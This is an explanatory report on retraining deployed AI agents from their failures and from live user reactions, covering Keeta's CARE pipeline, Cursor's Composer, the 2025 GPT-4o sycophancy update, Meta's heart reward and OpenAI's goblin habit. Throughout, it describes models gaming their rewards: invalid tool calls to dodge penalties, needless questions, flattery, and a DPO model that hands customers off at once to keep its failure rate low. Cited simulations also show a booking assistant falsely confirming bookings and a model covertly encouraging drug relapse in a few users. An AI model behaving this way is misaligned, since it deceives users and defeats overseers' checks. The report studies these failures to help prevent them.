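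Caixin's *Keeta Takes Meituan’s China Playbook to the Middle East* (2026) reports that Keeta, Meituan's international brand, is expanding quickly in the Gulf. Keeta's agent handles missing items, cold food, late deliveries, refunds and cancellations in seven markets, including Saudi Arabia, Brazil and Hong Kong. Keeta replaced the agent's bought-in model, GPT-5.4, with CARE-31B, which it built in-house from Gemma 4, an open-weight model with 31 billion parameters.

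### Starting from the old model's conversations

Keeta first used SFT to train Gemma on roughly 15,000 of GPT-5.4's past conversations. A screening model labeled each candidate conversation sound, defective or inconclusive, and Keeta kept only the sound ones. In an early snapshot, a single scenario made up 37.8% of conversations, so Keeta divided the training set as evenly as it could among regions and scenarios. It used every sound conversation from rare scenarios, which helps counter the loss of rare cases seen in model collapse.

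The resulting model, V0, passed 93.0% of simulated support cases, up from 79.0% for untuned Gemma. But the inspection confirmed a failure in 6.42% of V0's test conversations, compared with 5.59% for untuned Gemma and 4.60% for GPT-5.4. With 559 test cases, the gap between V0 and Gemma is only about five conversations and could be due to chance. Still, imitation had raised the pass rate without lowering the rate of confirmed failures. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the errors that appear only when the model acts on its own.

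### One refund inquiry under inspection

On 1 August 2026, a customer in Saudi Arabia complained that Keeta had charged for an order but never confirmed it. V0 asked which order the customer meant, and the software suggested one from a restaurant that Jiang and colleagues call Merchant B. The customer replied that the order was from Merchant A. V0 looked up the Merchant B order anyway and reported that it was complete and had no refund request. The customer repeated that the order was from Merchant A and said it was for desserts. V0 acknowledged this but then showed a card for the Merchant B order. The customer clicked to confirm the card and ended up with a human agent. V0 never looked up the dessert order.

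The inspection starts with a frozen copy of the conversation, the tool results, the order records and the relevant policy. The copy leaves out the model version, any earlier quality scores and any experiment labels. A judge that could see that another system had already marked the conversation as a failure might repeat that verdict.

A screening model then rates how suspicious each conversation is and points to the evidence. A low customer rating or a long exchange can raise the score, but neither is enough to mark a conversation as a likely failure. Detailed analysis takes a lot of resources, so the system selects conversations from three groups: the most suspicious, those near the threshold, and some that scored low or belong to rare types. The low-scoring conversations can reveal kinds of failure that the screening model has not learned to recognise.

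For each selected conversation, a model writes a case record that ties every conclusion to a specific piece of evidence. A separate reviewer uses the policy to challenge the record and returns a verdict of bad, expected or inconclusive. A conversation can lead to training only if the verdict is bad, the record identifies a single faulty turn, and the evidence is complete. The dessert conversation met these conditions after 18.5 minutes.

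Another conversation from the same day shows why a quick judgement isn't enough. A frustrated customer wanted a refund for an order cancelled because the courier was late. V0 never gave a refund status and showed a card for the wrong restaurant. But the tool that identifies the order had returned nothing, and the policy then allows the agent only to have the customer pick an order. The card was just the software's first suggestion. The first review rejected the analysis, and after corrections a second review classed the conversation as expected behaviour.

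The confirmed-failure rate is the number of bad verdicts divided by the number of all conversations in the set, including those that never reached detailed analysis. It therefore tends to be lower than the true failure rate. Jiang and colleagues have not yet reported how well the verdicts match those of human reviewers.

### Finding the cause before training

CARE first assigns each confirmed failure to a cause, because a failure does not prove that the model needs to change. Only failures of the model itself become training data.

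| Cause | What happens next |
|---|---|
| The model's decision | CARE builds a corrected example for training |
| Policy text or prompt | Its owner revises the text |
| Tool, harness or routing | Engineers repair the software |
| Judge | Keeta recalibrates the judge and discards the label |
| Infrastructure, such as a timeout | Engineers restore the service, and the case gets no quality label |

The dessert conversation is hard to classify. V0 ignored the restaurant the customer had named, but the order-identification tool had also returned Merchant B's order three times. If the tool made the first mistake, CARE sends the case to the engineers, even if the model also made mistakes later, so that the model doesn't learn to work around a broken tool. Jiang and colleagues do not report which cause CARE assigned.

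Where possible, CARE replays the decision and changes one thing at a time: the model, the policy text or the tool. If the error disappears only when the tool changes, the tool is the likely cause. A case whose cause remains unclear does not enter training.

Jiang and colleagues do not report how often these attributions are right, and other work suggests that the task is hard. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) had models read transcripts of failed runs and name the step that caused the failure. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that writes CARE's corrections, found the right step in 51% of short transcripts (nine steps on average) and 25% of long ones (29 steps on average). The best result on the long transcripts was 39%. These models worked from direct prompts and judged teams of agents. CARE's replays and separate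 reviews may well make it more accurate, but nobody outside Keeta can tell by how much.

### Repairing one decision

When the model is at fault, CARE cuts the conversation at the first wrong decision. The later turns make poor training examples because they respond to a situation a corrected agent would not have created. In the dessert conversation, the inspection placed the first error at the reply about Merchant B's order. If CARE attributed that error to the model, it would keep the turns before the reply as input and treat the turns after it, including the customer's second correction, as hindsight.

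GPT-5.6 Sol then writes the smallest change that fixes the one wrong reply. It can use hindsight to see what was wrong, but the new reply may state only what the agent could have known at the time. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, a status tool returned only "not picked up", and the agent claimed that the food was still being prepared. The repair can remove this claim but cannot replace it with the order's real status if that became known only later, because training on such a reply would teach the model to assert facts it hasn't checked.

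The repair must also follow the policy that applied on the day of the failure. That policy is part of the model's input, so an example can remain correct after the policy changes. The lamp shop's refund on day 20 would still be a good example after the cut to 14 days, as long as the example includes the 30-day policy. Keeta mixes policy versions so that the model learns to follow whichever one it receives. Keeta tests each new model only on the latest policy, so it is unknown whether this works.

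Ordinary code checks that the repair changes nothing else and that any tool call has a valid format. An independent verifier then separately checks several points, including whether the model was at fault and whether the repair fixes the problem and follows the policy. A repair that fails any check stays out of training. The verifier checks only the repaired reply, so the conversation might still have gone wrong later.

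Keeta also typically keeps no more than two repairs for each kind of repeated request for a human agent, since these would otherwise dominate the training. The fifth round used 280 repairs.

### Learning from an informed copy

CARE trains the model by on-policy self-distillation rather than by having it copy the repaired replies. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) developed this method for mathematics. One model serves as both student and teacher. The student sees only the problem and writes an answer, while the teacher also sees a worked solution. The teacher doesn't write an answer. It reads the student's and, at each position, computes its own probabilities for the next token. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

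In CARE, each training step works as follows:

1. The current model receives the input from just before the error and writes a new reply.
2. A frozen copy of the model, saved at the start of the round, receives the same input plus a note. The note contains the diagnosis, the policy in force and the verified repair.
3. At each token of the new reply, both models produce probabilities for the next token.
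4. Training moves the current model's probabilities towards those of the informed copy. The current model never sees the note.

For one token, the loss (the quantity that training reduces) is

loss = max(0, Σ q(v) × [ln q(v) − ln p(v)]),

where the sum runs over the 32 tokens v that the informed copy considers most likely, q(v) is the copy's probability for v, and p(v) is the current model's. CARE averages this loss over all the tokens in a batch of replies.

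Suppose the reply so far reads "Your order". The informed copy gives a 90% probability to "has", as in "has not been picked up", and 10% to "is", as in "is being prepared". The current model gives them 20% and 80%. With these invented numbers, the loss is 0.9 × ln(0.9 ÷ 0.2) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 ÷ 0.8), or about 1.15. Where the note makes no difference, the two models start with the same probabilities and the loss is zero. Training therefore mostly changes the probabilities of the few words that the repair affects.

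The sum covers only 32 tokens, so it can be negative, but only when the current model already gives those tokens more total probability than the copy does. Setting the loss to zero in these cases stops training from concentrating the model's choices even further.

Freezing the copy (the teacher) for a whole round prevents the current model (the student) from shifting its own target. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Denser ≠ Better*, using a related method on mathematics. When the teacher moved 5% of the way towards the student after every step, the average score over five tests ended at 65.3%, below the untrained model's 67.4%. A frozen teacher gave 71.9%. Replacing the teacher every ten steps and freezing it in between, the schedule closest to CARE's, gave 72.9%.

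A frozen teacher did not prevent forgetting, though. When the team trained a model on mathematics, science, tool use and coding in turn, it lost nearly all of its gain in mathematics, and its tool-use score fell from 48.9% before training to 9.9%. A model trained with conventional RL finished with higher scores than it started with in every category. CARE's rounds all concern customer service, so they may interfere with each other less.

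It is also unclear how much the model learns from the content of the notes. In *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on mathematics problems with different teachers. Accuracy rose by 3.1 points when the teacher saw a polished solution, by 1.8 when it saw no solution, and by 1.7 when it saw the answer to a different problem, so much of the gain did not come from the solution. In that study the teacher ran in the model's reasoning mode while the student answered directly, so their probabilities differed even when the teacher saw no solution. CARE's two models apparently differ only in the note, so without it the loss would start at zero. A fairer test for CARE would be to give the copy a note from an unrelated conversation, but Jiang and colleagues report no such test.

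### Five rounds of retraining

Keeta keeps its training failures separate from its test cases, because a model tested on the failures it was trained on could pass by remembering the repairs. The training failures come from real customers, while a program generates the test cases from the current policy text. It creates one case for each point where a fact or action changes the right decision. For example, when a customer reports that an order hasn't arrived, the records show it on its way in one case and delivered in another. An agent that gives the same answer to both will fail at least one.

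The simulated customer knows only what a real customer would have seen, and the agent can learn the state of an order only by looking it up. Neither sees the pass criteria. To pass, the agent must take the required steps, avoid forbidden ones and leave the order records in the right state. The inspection then checks the same conversations for other mistakes, such as poor language or a reply that breaks the policy.

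| Model | Simulated cases passed | Confirmed failures | Combined score | Online satisfaction compared with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 96.80% | 4.60% | 96.10 | – |
| Untuned Gemma | 79.00% | 5.59% | 86.71 | – |
| V0 | 93.00% | 6.42% | 93.29 | −4.57 |
| V1 | 93.12% | 4.35% | 94.39 | −8.02 |
| V2 | 94.58% | 4.72% | 94.93 | −4.87 |
| V3 | 95.30% | 4.47% | 95.42 | −3.13 |
| V4 | 95.17% | 4.11% | 95.53 | +0.34 |
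| V5 | 94.10% | 1.97% | 96.07 | +1.73 |

*Satisfaction is the share of customer ratings with four or five stars, and the differences are in percentage points.*

Almost all of the drop in confirmed failures came in the first and last rounds. From V1 to V4 the count changed by no more than about three cases, then it fell from 23 to 11 in V5. With so few cases, V5's true failure rate could be from about 1.1% to 3.5% through sampling error alone. V5 was also the best of four training configurations that Keeta compared on the same 559 cases, so its score probably slightly overstates its performance. Two of the other three configurations scored below V4, even though they used the same repairs.

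In the online comparison, Keeta split its customers between CARE-31B and GPT-5.4 during the same weeks. V1 trailed GPT-5.4 by more than V0 had, although both of V1's offline scores were better. Jiang and colleagues note that the early periods had few ratings, so this may be noise. The differences for the last two versions, V4 (p = 0.85) and V5 (p = 0.47), are not statistically significant. The p-value for V5 is consistent with anything from about 3 points worse than GPT-5.4 to 6 points better.

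Keeta's engineers also changed the software around the model between versions. Both models received each change at the same time, so the comparison with GPT-5.4 within a period remains fair. But better software may explain part of the improvement from V0 to V5.

The savings in time and money are clearer. V5's median reply time was 27.7% shorter than GPT-5.4's, and switching completely to V5 would cut the cost per service order by 70.5%, not counting the cost of research or extra staff.

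### When the model copies the repairs directly

Keeta also tried the 280 repairs with two more common training methods. Both started from V4 and had the same training budget as self-distillation.

The first was SFT on the repaired replies. The model became unstable and began making tool calls without stopping. It failed a preliminary check with a single test case, so Keeta never ran the full test.

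The second was direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to make the repaired reply more probable relative to the original wrong one. The resulting model handed customers to human staff in its first reply and passed only 15.1% of simulated cases. An operator who watched only the confirmed-failure rate would still have chosen this model. Its rate was 1.88%, slightly better than V5's, because its conversations ended immediately and left little room for mistakes.

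Jiang and colleagues blame the small number of examples. SFT fits every word of a repair, including phrases that GPT-5.6 Sol happened to choose, and 280 examples do little to preserve the rest of the model's behaviour. SFT had worked for V0 with about fifty times as much data. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, also found that self-distillation beat SFT on new tasks and caused much less forgetting.

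SFT might still work with a small set of repairs. Jiang and colleagues do not report trying smaller updates or mixing the repairs with the original 15,000 conversations, either of which might have kept the model stable.

Keeta chose not to use RL on customer ratings. Most customers don't leave a rating, and those who do may be judging the courier or the food rather than the agent. A model judge could score every conversation, but the agent might learn to exploit the judge.

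### How an average can hide a loss

A new version can replace the old one only if its combined score is at least as high. The score is

combined score = ½ × [cases passed + (100 − confirmed failures)],

with both figures in per cent. The new version also has to do well enough in an online comparison with GPT-5.4, and a person has to approve it. Jiang and colleagues give no numerical threshold for the online step, and V1 became the basis for V2 despite trailing GPT-5.4 by 8 points.

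The combined score rose in every round, but its components did not always improve. V2 had more confirmed failures than V1. V5 passed about six fewer simulated cases than V4 but had 12 fewer confirmed failures, so the average still rose. The share of simulated cases passed fell in each of the last two rounds, dropping from 95.30% to 94.10% over both.

The rule would have accepted a much larger loss. A candidate with no confirmed failures could have replaced V4 while passing only 91.1% of cases, about 23 fewer cases than V4 passed. The value of that exchange depends on how serious the failures are. For example, a confirmed failure might be a clumsy reply, while a failed simulation might be a refund the agent never issued.

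Keeta could set a separate limit on how far each score may fall. A very tight limit would also reject good versions, since a difference of six cases in 559 may be chance. Averages over scenarios can likewise hide poor results in some of them. In V5's online trial, its satisfaction score was 5.9 points higher than GPT-5.4's for complaints about food quality but 3.3 points lower for refunds and compensation, though each figure is based on few ratings.

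### The outside model that finds the mistakes

CARE-31B supplies the conversations and serves as its own teacher, but an external frontier model handles the screening, analysis, review and attribution, and GPT-5.6 Sol writes the repairs. Keeta divided the work this way to keep CARE-31B from reinforcing its own mistakes by judging its own work.

An outside inspector can miss mistakes too. CARE uses the same inspection procedure to choose failures for training and to grade the next version, so any kind of mistake the inspector consistently misses never leads to a repair and never counts in the confirmed-failure rate. The model can also learn to avoid whatever the inspector detects, which makes the rate fall by more than the service improves.

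The simulation's pass rate is less exposed to this problem because it depends on the order records. In the last round, the pass rate fell while the inspected rate improved sharply. That could be chance, a real trade of one kind of error for another, or a sign that V5 had adapted to the inspector. Having people label a random sample of V4's and V5's conversations, without knowing which version produced each, could help distinguish these explanations.

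The simulation may have gaps of its own. Jiang and colleagues have not yet measured how closely its customers and conversations resemble real ones.

The researchers suggest that CARE-31B could eventually write its own repairs, while outside models still handle inspection, attribution and verification. That would remove one dependence on GPT-5.6 Sol, but the verifier would have to catch any errors CARE-31B introduced into its own training data.

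## Agents trained on the reactions of live users

Keeta decided against RL on customer ratings because few customers leave them and those who do may be rating the food. A coding agent gets more informative reactions. Programmers judge an edit when they keep it, undo it or complain about it, even if they never click on a rating. Cursor, which makes a popular coding tool, turns these reactions into rewards and uses RL to update the weights of its agent, Composer, as often as every five hours.

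*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) described this method in March 2026. SpaceX completed a $60 billion purchase of Cursor in August (The Information, *Inside Musk’s First Address to Cursor*), and the product became Grok Build on 30 November (Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*).

### A new version every five hours

Developers usually train coding agents in simulation, where a program sets up a codebase, the agent attempts a task and the result earns a reward. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes such training, in sessions that imitate real ones as closely as possible. But Jackson and colleagues point out that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano also described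 models that detect a fake environment and try tricks there to earn more reward.

Cursor first trained on live reactions with Tab, its autocomplete feature. Cursor gives a worked example in which an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing 0. If a programmer accepts a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

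Showing a suggestion therefore pays only when its chance of acceptance is above 25%, which is the threshold the example was meant to produce.

Composer's training follows a longer cycle:

1. Software in the editor records how programmers respond to the current version, over billions of tokens of use.
2. Cursor's data pipeline converts the responses into rewards.
3. Training adjusts all of the model's weights.
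4. The new version takes a set of tests, including CursorBench, which consists of tasks from the work of Cursor's own engineers.
5. If the tests show no significant regression, the new version replaces the old one.

The loop's speed keeps the data on-policy or nearly so, because the model being trained is almost the same as the one that produced the conversations. Individual reactions are noisy, so each update needs a large batch of them.

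A five-hour cycle allows about 34 releases a week, so losses too small to detect one at a time could build up and do real damage within days, a problem called bio-creep. For the gate, Jackson and colleagues describe a comparison with the previous version but don't mention one with older versions.

Cursor reports an A/B test for Composer 1.5, in which different groups of users received different versions. The agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and latency fell by 10.3%. The post gives no sample sizes or margins of error. The first two figures measure the kind of reaction that Cursor trains on, so they show that the training worked as intended. They don't show that the code was better, because a programmer can keep an edit that contains a bug.

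### Broken tool calls that cost nothing

Composer calls tools to read files or run commands, and some of its calls are invalid. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid calls from the training data. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example received no negative reward.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that success earns +1 and failure −1. An agent that succeeds with probability p can expect p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 from an honest attempt. On a hard task with a 20% chance of success, that is −0.6. A discarded example doesn't change the model, so it works like a reward of 0. The broken call is therefore the better choice on this task and on any other with a chance of success below 50%.

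Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples. In this calculation, a broken call then earns −1, so a real attempt is better whenever it has any chance of success.

Training never rewarded broken calls directly. It made failed attempts less probable, and because the probabilities of all possible actions sum to one, actions that escaped the penalty, including broken calls, became more probable. Discarding data is therefore riskier in RL than in SFT. In SFT, the model learns nothing from a discarded bad trace. RL also learns from failures, so discarding a failed run removes the penalty the model would have received.

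In RL, an operator can safely discard runs only if the agent cannot influence which runs are discarded. Keeta gives no quality label to conversations spoiled by a timeout, which is reasonable because its current method trains only on confirmed and repaired mistakes. If Keeta switched to RL, its agent could learn to make slow requests during difficult complaints so that the conversation timed out before it received a bad score.

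Simulated training raises the same problem when a run exceeds the maximum length. Some teams drop these runs. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* cites one group that found dropping them made outputs grow too quickly, and others that had mixed results. In small trials, Cursor saw no benefit from dropping them and kept them.

Jackson and colleagues don't explain how they found the broken calls. An operator could look for such errors by tracking the share of runs it discards, especially on hard tasks, where that share would rise first.

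### Questions instead of edits

Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, so it could not lose points for code it had not written. It learned to ask a clarifying question when an edit was risky. Cursor wants the agent to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward also favoured unnecessary questions.

The table below uses the same invented rewards of +1 for a successful edit and −1 for a failed one. In the last column, the reward for a question is the reward for the edit that follows it, minus 0.1 for the user's time.

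| Request | Chance that an edit succeeds | Edit now | Ask, if questions score 0 | Ask, if the later edit counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and easy | 90% | +0.8 | 0 | +0.7 |
| Clear but hard | 40% | −0.2 | 0 | −0.3 |
| Ambiguous | 40%, or 80% after an answer | −0.2 | 0 | +0.5 |

If questions score 0, the agent gets its best score by asking about both the hard request and the ambiguous one, although an answer helps only with the ambiguous one. It can also stop after asking and never write the code. If the later edit counts toward the score, asking improves the score only when the request is ambiguous.

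Jackson and colleagues attribute the problem to a quirk in the reward function that kept the incentive from reversing, but they don't describe the quirk. Without a fix, the share of responses with edits would have dropped steeply. Cursor noticed the fall through monitoring and changed the reward until the share stabilised. The post doesn't give the new formula, so the last column shows only one possible version.

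A reward of 0 for doing nothing isn't a mistake in itself. Tab's example deliberately uses one to produce a particular threshold, whereas Composer's zeros were side effects of how Cursor collected and scored the data.

Simulated training needs similar monitoring. While training Composer 2, Cursor saw the model start leaving long chains of reasoning in code comments, or using only the terminal and no other tools. The team occasionally added new rewards to correct such habits.

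### Do real users expose cheating?

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training increases the risk of reward hacking, because the model can exploit any step between the user's reaction and the reward. But they argue that the hacking is also easier to catch. A model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, whereas real users are trying to get work done and will object. Each attempted hack therefore helps developers find a flaw in the training system.

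*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of a model that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta trained it mainly with reward models, which predict the preferences of trained annotators. On conversations from real traffic, the reward model rated version 12 above its predecessor 70.7% of the time, compared with the usual 50–65%. But in a seven-day test with real users, one measure of engagement barely changed and the other fell by 2.9%. Version 12 had learned to score higher with the reward model without pleasing users more. Meta now treats a reward-model win rate above 65% as a warning sign.

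Composer's own hacks support the argument less well. Broken tool calls annoy users, but Cursor's pipeline discarded the examples that could have recorded that annoyance. The post credits Cursor's monitoring, not users' complaints, with catching the needless questions. A user's objection helps only if it affects the reward or reaches someone at the company who can act on it.

Both hacks arose because the reward did not capture what users want. If it did, a higher reward would mean a better model by definition, as Jackson and colleagues write. Users are most likely to supply the missing information when they notice a problem quickly, such as when code won't run or an agent asks a pointless question. Their reactions are a worse guide when the error pleases them.

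### The GPT-4o update that users liked

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considers these ratings useful, since a thumbs down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. This early assessment doesn't separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

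OpenAI's offline tests of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and OpenAI had no release test for it. The company launched the update despite the testers' impressions and later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it appeared because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had also become part of the reward. If users rate flattery highly, a model trained on their ratings will flatter them and then score well when OpenAI checks the ratings.

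The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours.

Real users therefore helped expose the problem within days, even though their ratings had probably helped cause it. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. Users may give one flattering reply a thumbs up but tire of flattery over many conversations.

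OpenAI could remove the flattery by restoring a single earlier model because it released such updates months apart. On Cursor's schedule, nine more versions could have come out during the two days OpenAI spent watching this update, each trained on reactions to the version before, so going back one version would not have been enough.

After the rollback, OpenAI committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems even when A/B results look good, and began adding sycophancy tests to its release process.

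### A reward for hearts

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, measured how a chatbot changes as its training gives more weight to user approval. Users of Meta's AI assistant can put a heart on a reply, and do so for about one message in a thousand. The team trained a model to predict hearts and used its score as a reward alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. They compared three versions of the assistant, each on at least a million prompts from real users.

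| Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

*Changes in hearts and helpfulness are relative to the version with no weight on hearts.*

The 28% increase amounts to 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. Much of it came from a more cheerful tone, but the assistant also learned to say goodbye. Users often give a heart as they leave, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to receive one. The version trained with the most weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was still typing.

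The two versions of Meta's assistant trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version that was not. This was too few, whereas Composer had learned to ask too many. Both agents learned these habits because of what their rewards happened to count.

The heart predictor had been tested beforehand on ten earlier versions of the assistant, and its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. New users who gave more hearts were also more likely to be active in their second week. But none of those ten versions had been trained on the predictor's score. Training a model on a good measure of satisfaction can make the measure less reliable, because the model can learn easier ways to raise it than satisfying users.

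Meta's character project used such signals more cautiously. Nie, Guan and colleagues found that the signals stayed noisy despite extensive filtering. They predicted whether a user would give a thumbs up or keep chatting, and used these predictions only to select examples for SFT. They consider RL on user signals an open research question.

### What users cannot see

Before these live results, Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied the same kind of training in simulation in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They repeatedly trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on ratings from users played by language models.

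In one setting, the model was a booking assistant whose tool always returned an error. The user could not see the tool's output and tended to give a bad rating when the assistant mentioned the error. Over several rounds, the assistant learned to report that the booking had gone through. At other times it cast doubt on the trip or carried on as if it had never tried to book.

The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. This stopped the false confirmations, but the assistant learned to steer users away from booking, for example by mentioning bad weather at the destination. The filter rejected open lies more often than subtle discouragement, so more of the discouragement stayed in the training data.

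In another setting, simulated users asked for support with harmful plans, such as a return to drug use. Only 2% of them rated encouragement well. The model learned to recognise these users and encourage them, while giving everyone else suitable advice. This strategy earns the highest reward because encouraging everyone would lose good ratings from the other 98%. Targeting so few users also makes the harm hard to find. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model, and an average satisfaction score would have looked excellent.

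Adding conventional safety examples to the training data, in some runs as much as 75% of it, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. It did improve the model's scores on the standard tests, which could have falsely reassured a developer.

The simulated users followed prompts written to produce ratings that an agent could exploit, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of their set-up are unrealistic. The experiments show what agents can learn from such ratings, but not how often deployed agents learn it.

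The booking example also applies to support agents. If the lamp shop trained its agent on customers' thanks, an agent that falsely announced a refund would be rewarded, because the customer would thank it and find out only a week later, from a bank statement. Checking the payment record, as Keeta's simulator does, would remove the incentive to lie. But the agent could still earn thanks by paying refunds that the shop doesn't owe.

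### Errors that surface later

Many faults in code have no equivalent of the payment record. Composer usually received a user's reaction within an hour of suggesting an edit, but a security hole may stay hidden for months.

Suppose that programmers keep 95% of an agent's quick fixes and 90% of its careful ones, which take longer to read. If a kept edit scores +1 and an undone edit scores −1, quick fixes average 0.90 and careful ones 0.80. Now suppose that 20% of all quick fixes and 2% of all careful ones cause a fault a month later, and that each fault subtracts 1 from the score. Careful fixes then average 0.78 and quick ones 0.70. An agent trained on the first hour's reactions will still learn to prefer quick fixes. If a new version is released every five hours, the agent could go through 144 versions before the first of those faults appears.

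Waiting a month before training would let the reward reflect the faults, but the data would then come from a model up to 144 versions old. Jackson and colleagues warn that off-policy training is harder and makes the model more likely to carry a behaviour past the point where it helps. An operator could instead continue training on early reactions while following a random sample of edits for several months, then adjust the reward according to which early reactions predicted lasting success. It would have to repeat the comparison, since the heart predictor's record shows that a reliable signal can become unreliable once a model trains on it.

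Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to arrive more slowly as agents take on longer tasks in the background, since users may return only every few hours. The feedback would be rarer but clearer, because users would be judging a finished result instead of a single edit. Cursor has since moved further towards such tasks. Its *Introducing Grok 4.7* describes a model whose RL concentrated on problems that take many hours.

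A finished result is easier to judge only if someone examines it. A programmer who returns to several thousand lines of new code may run it, see that it works and approve it without reading most of it. Code with faults the programmer missed would earn the same reward as good code. It could also enter the training data of later models, since Cursor trained Grok 4.5 on trillions of tokens that include developers' interactions with agents.

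## A verbal habit that spread across OpenAI's models

When one model's output becomes training data for the next, a habit can outlast the model that first acquired it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a mostly harmless case. Over several releases, the company's models mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures more and more often in their metaphors. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward meant for one optional personality that produced only a small share of ChatGPT's responses.

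### From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5

OpenAI first saw the habit clearly in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1, though it may have started earlier. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so the company checked its replies for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed the word "goblin" a few times asked the team to include it. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. No test score had dropped, and a single "goblin" in an answer could even be charming, so the increase did not look especially alarming at the time.

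Goblin mentions rose much further with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI looked at which responses contained them. ChatGPT lets users choose a personality, and the prompt for the Nerdy personality asked for playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, so the word was about 78 times as common per response under Nerdy as elsewhere.

A playful prompt could explain why Nerdy mentioned goblins more than other personalities did, but not why the mentions kept growing. A chart from OpenAI, reproduced in Northeastern Global News' *ChatGPT has a goblin problem*, shows that mentions under Nerdy grew by 3,881%, or about 40-fold, between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They grew by 737% under Quirky and 453% under Cynical, and changed little or declined slightly under Professional and Efficient.

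OpenAI suspected that its training had caused the habit. It used Codex to compare replies generated during RL that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with replies to the same tasks that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets audited, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style tended to give higher scores to the replies with these words. OpenAI does not explain why.

The company retired Nerdy in March 2026. GPT-5.5 never offered that personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4.

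### How the habit left its original setting

OpenAI describes a feedback loop with five steps:

1. Training rewards playful replies under the Nerdy prompt.
2. Some of those replies contain a goblin, so training makes goblins more probable as well.
3. The model mentions goblins more often in the replies it writes during training.
4. Some of these replies become examples for SFT.
5. The model that learns from them uses the word even more readily.

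The same weights produce replies with and without the Nerdy prompt, so training that makes "goblin" more probable after that prompt can also make it more probable after others. OpenAI tracked mentions during training with and without the prompt and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion. For example, if mentions rose from 1% to 10% of replies with the prompt, they might rise from 0.01% to 0.1% without it, and someone who read a few hundred ordinary replies would probably still find none.

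A simple model shows why such a habit can stay inconspicuous for a long time and then grow quickly. Suppose a fraction p of replies contain the habit and earn an average reward of r₁, while the rest earn r₀. If a single number, the log-odds of the habit, controls how often it appears, basic RL pushes that number up in proportion to

p × (1 − p) × (r₁ − r₀).

With the same difference in reward, RL reinforces the habit about 90 times as strongly when it appears in 10% of replies as when it appears in 0.1%, because training can reward a goblin only after the model produces one. Real training methods often rescale rewards, so the exact ratio won't hold. Still, SFT on replies containing goblins can give the next round of RL more goblins to reward.

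*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a more general way to measure these pressures. The framework quantifies which parts of training make a trait more common. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, led to the hypothesis that more varied RL makes a model more likely to reason about how to earn reward.

OpenAI's comparison of replies with and without creatures roughly measures one such pressure. The 76.2% figure is the share of datasets in which the pressure was positive and doesn't show how strong it was. The goblins also spread to settings where they didn't earn the Nerdy reward. A habit can spread this way if training in those settings doesn't penalise it, and an occasional goblin rarely makes an answer wrong.

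### What OpenAI measured and what it inferred

OpenAI counted the mentions, measured how much the reward favored them, and observed that they rose in parallel with and without the Nerdy prompt. It also searched GPT-5.5's SFT data and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". The words "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" were also tics, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

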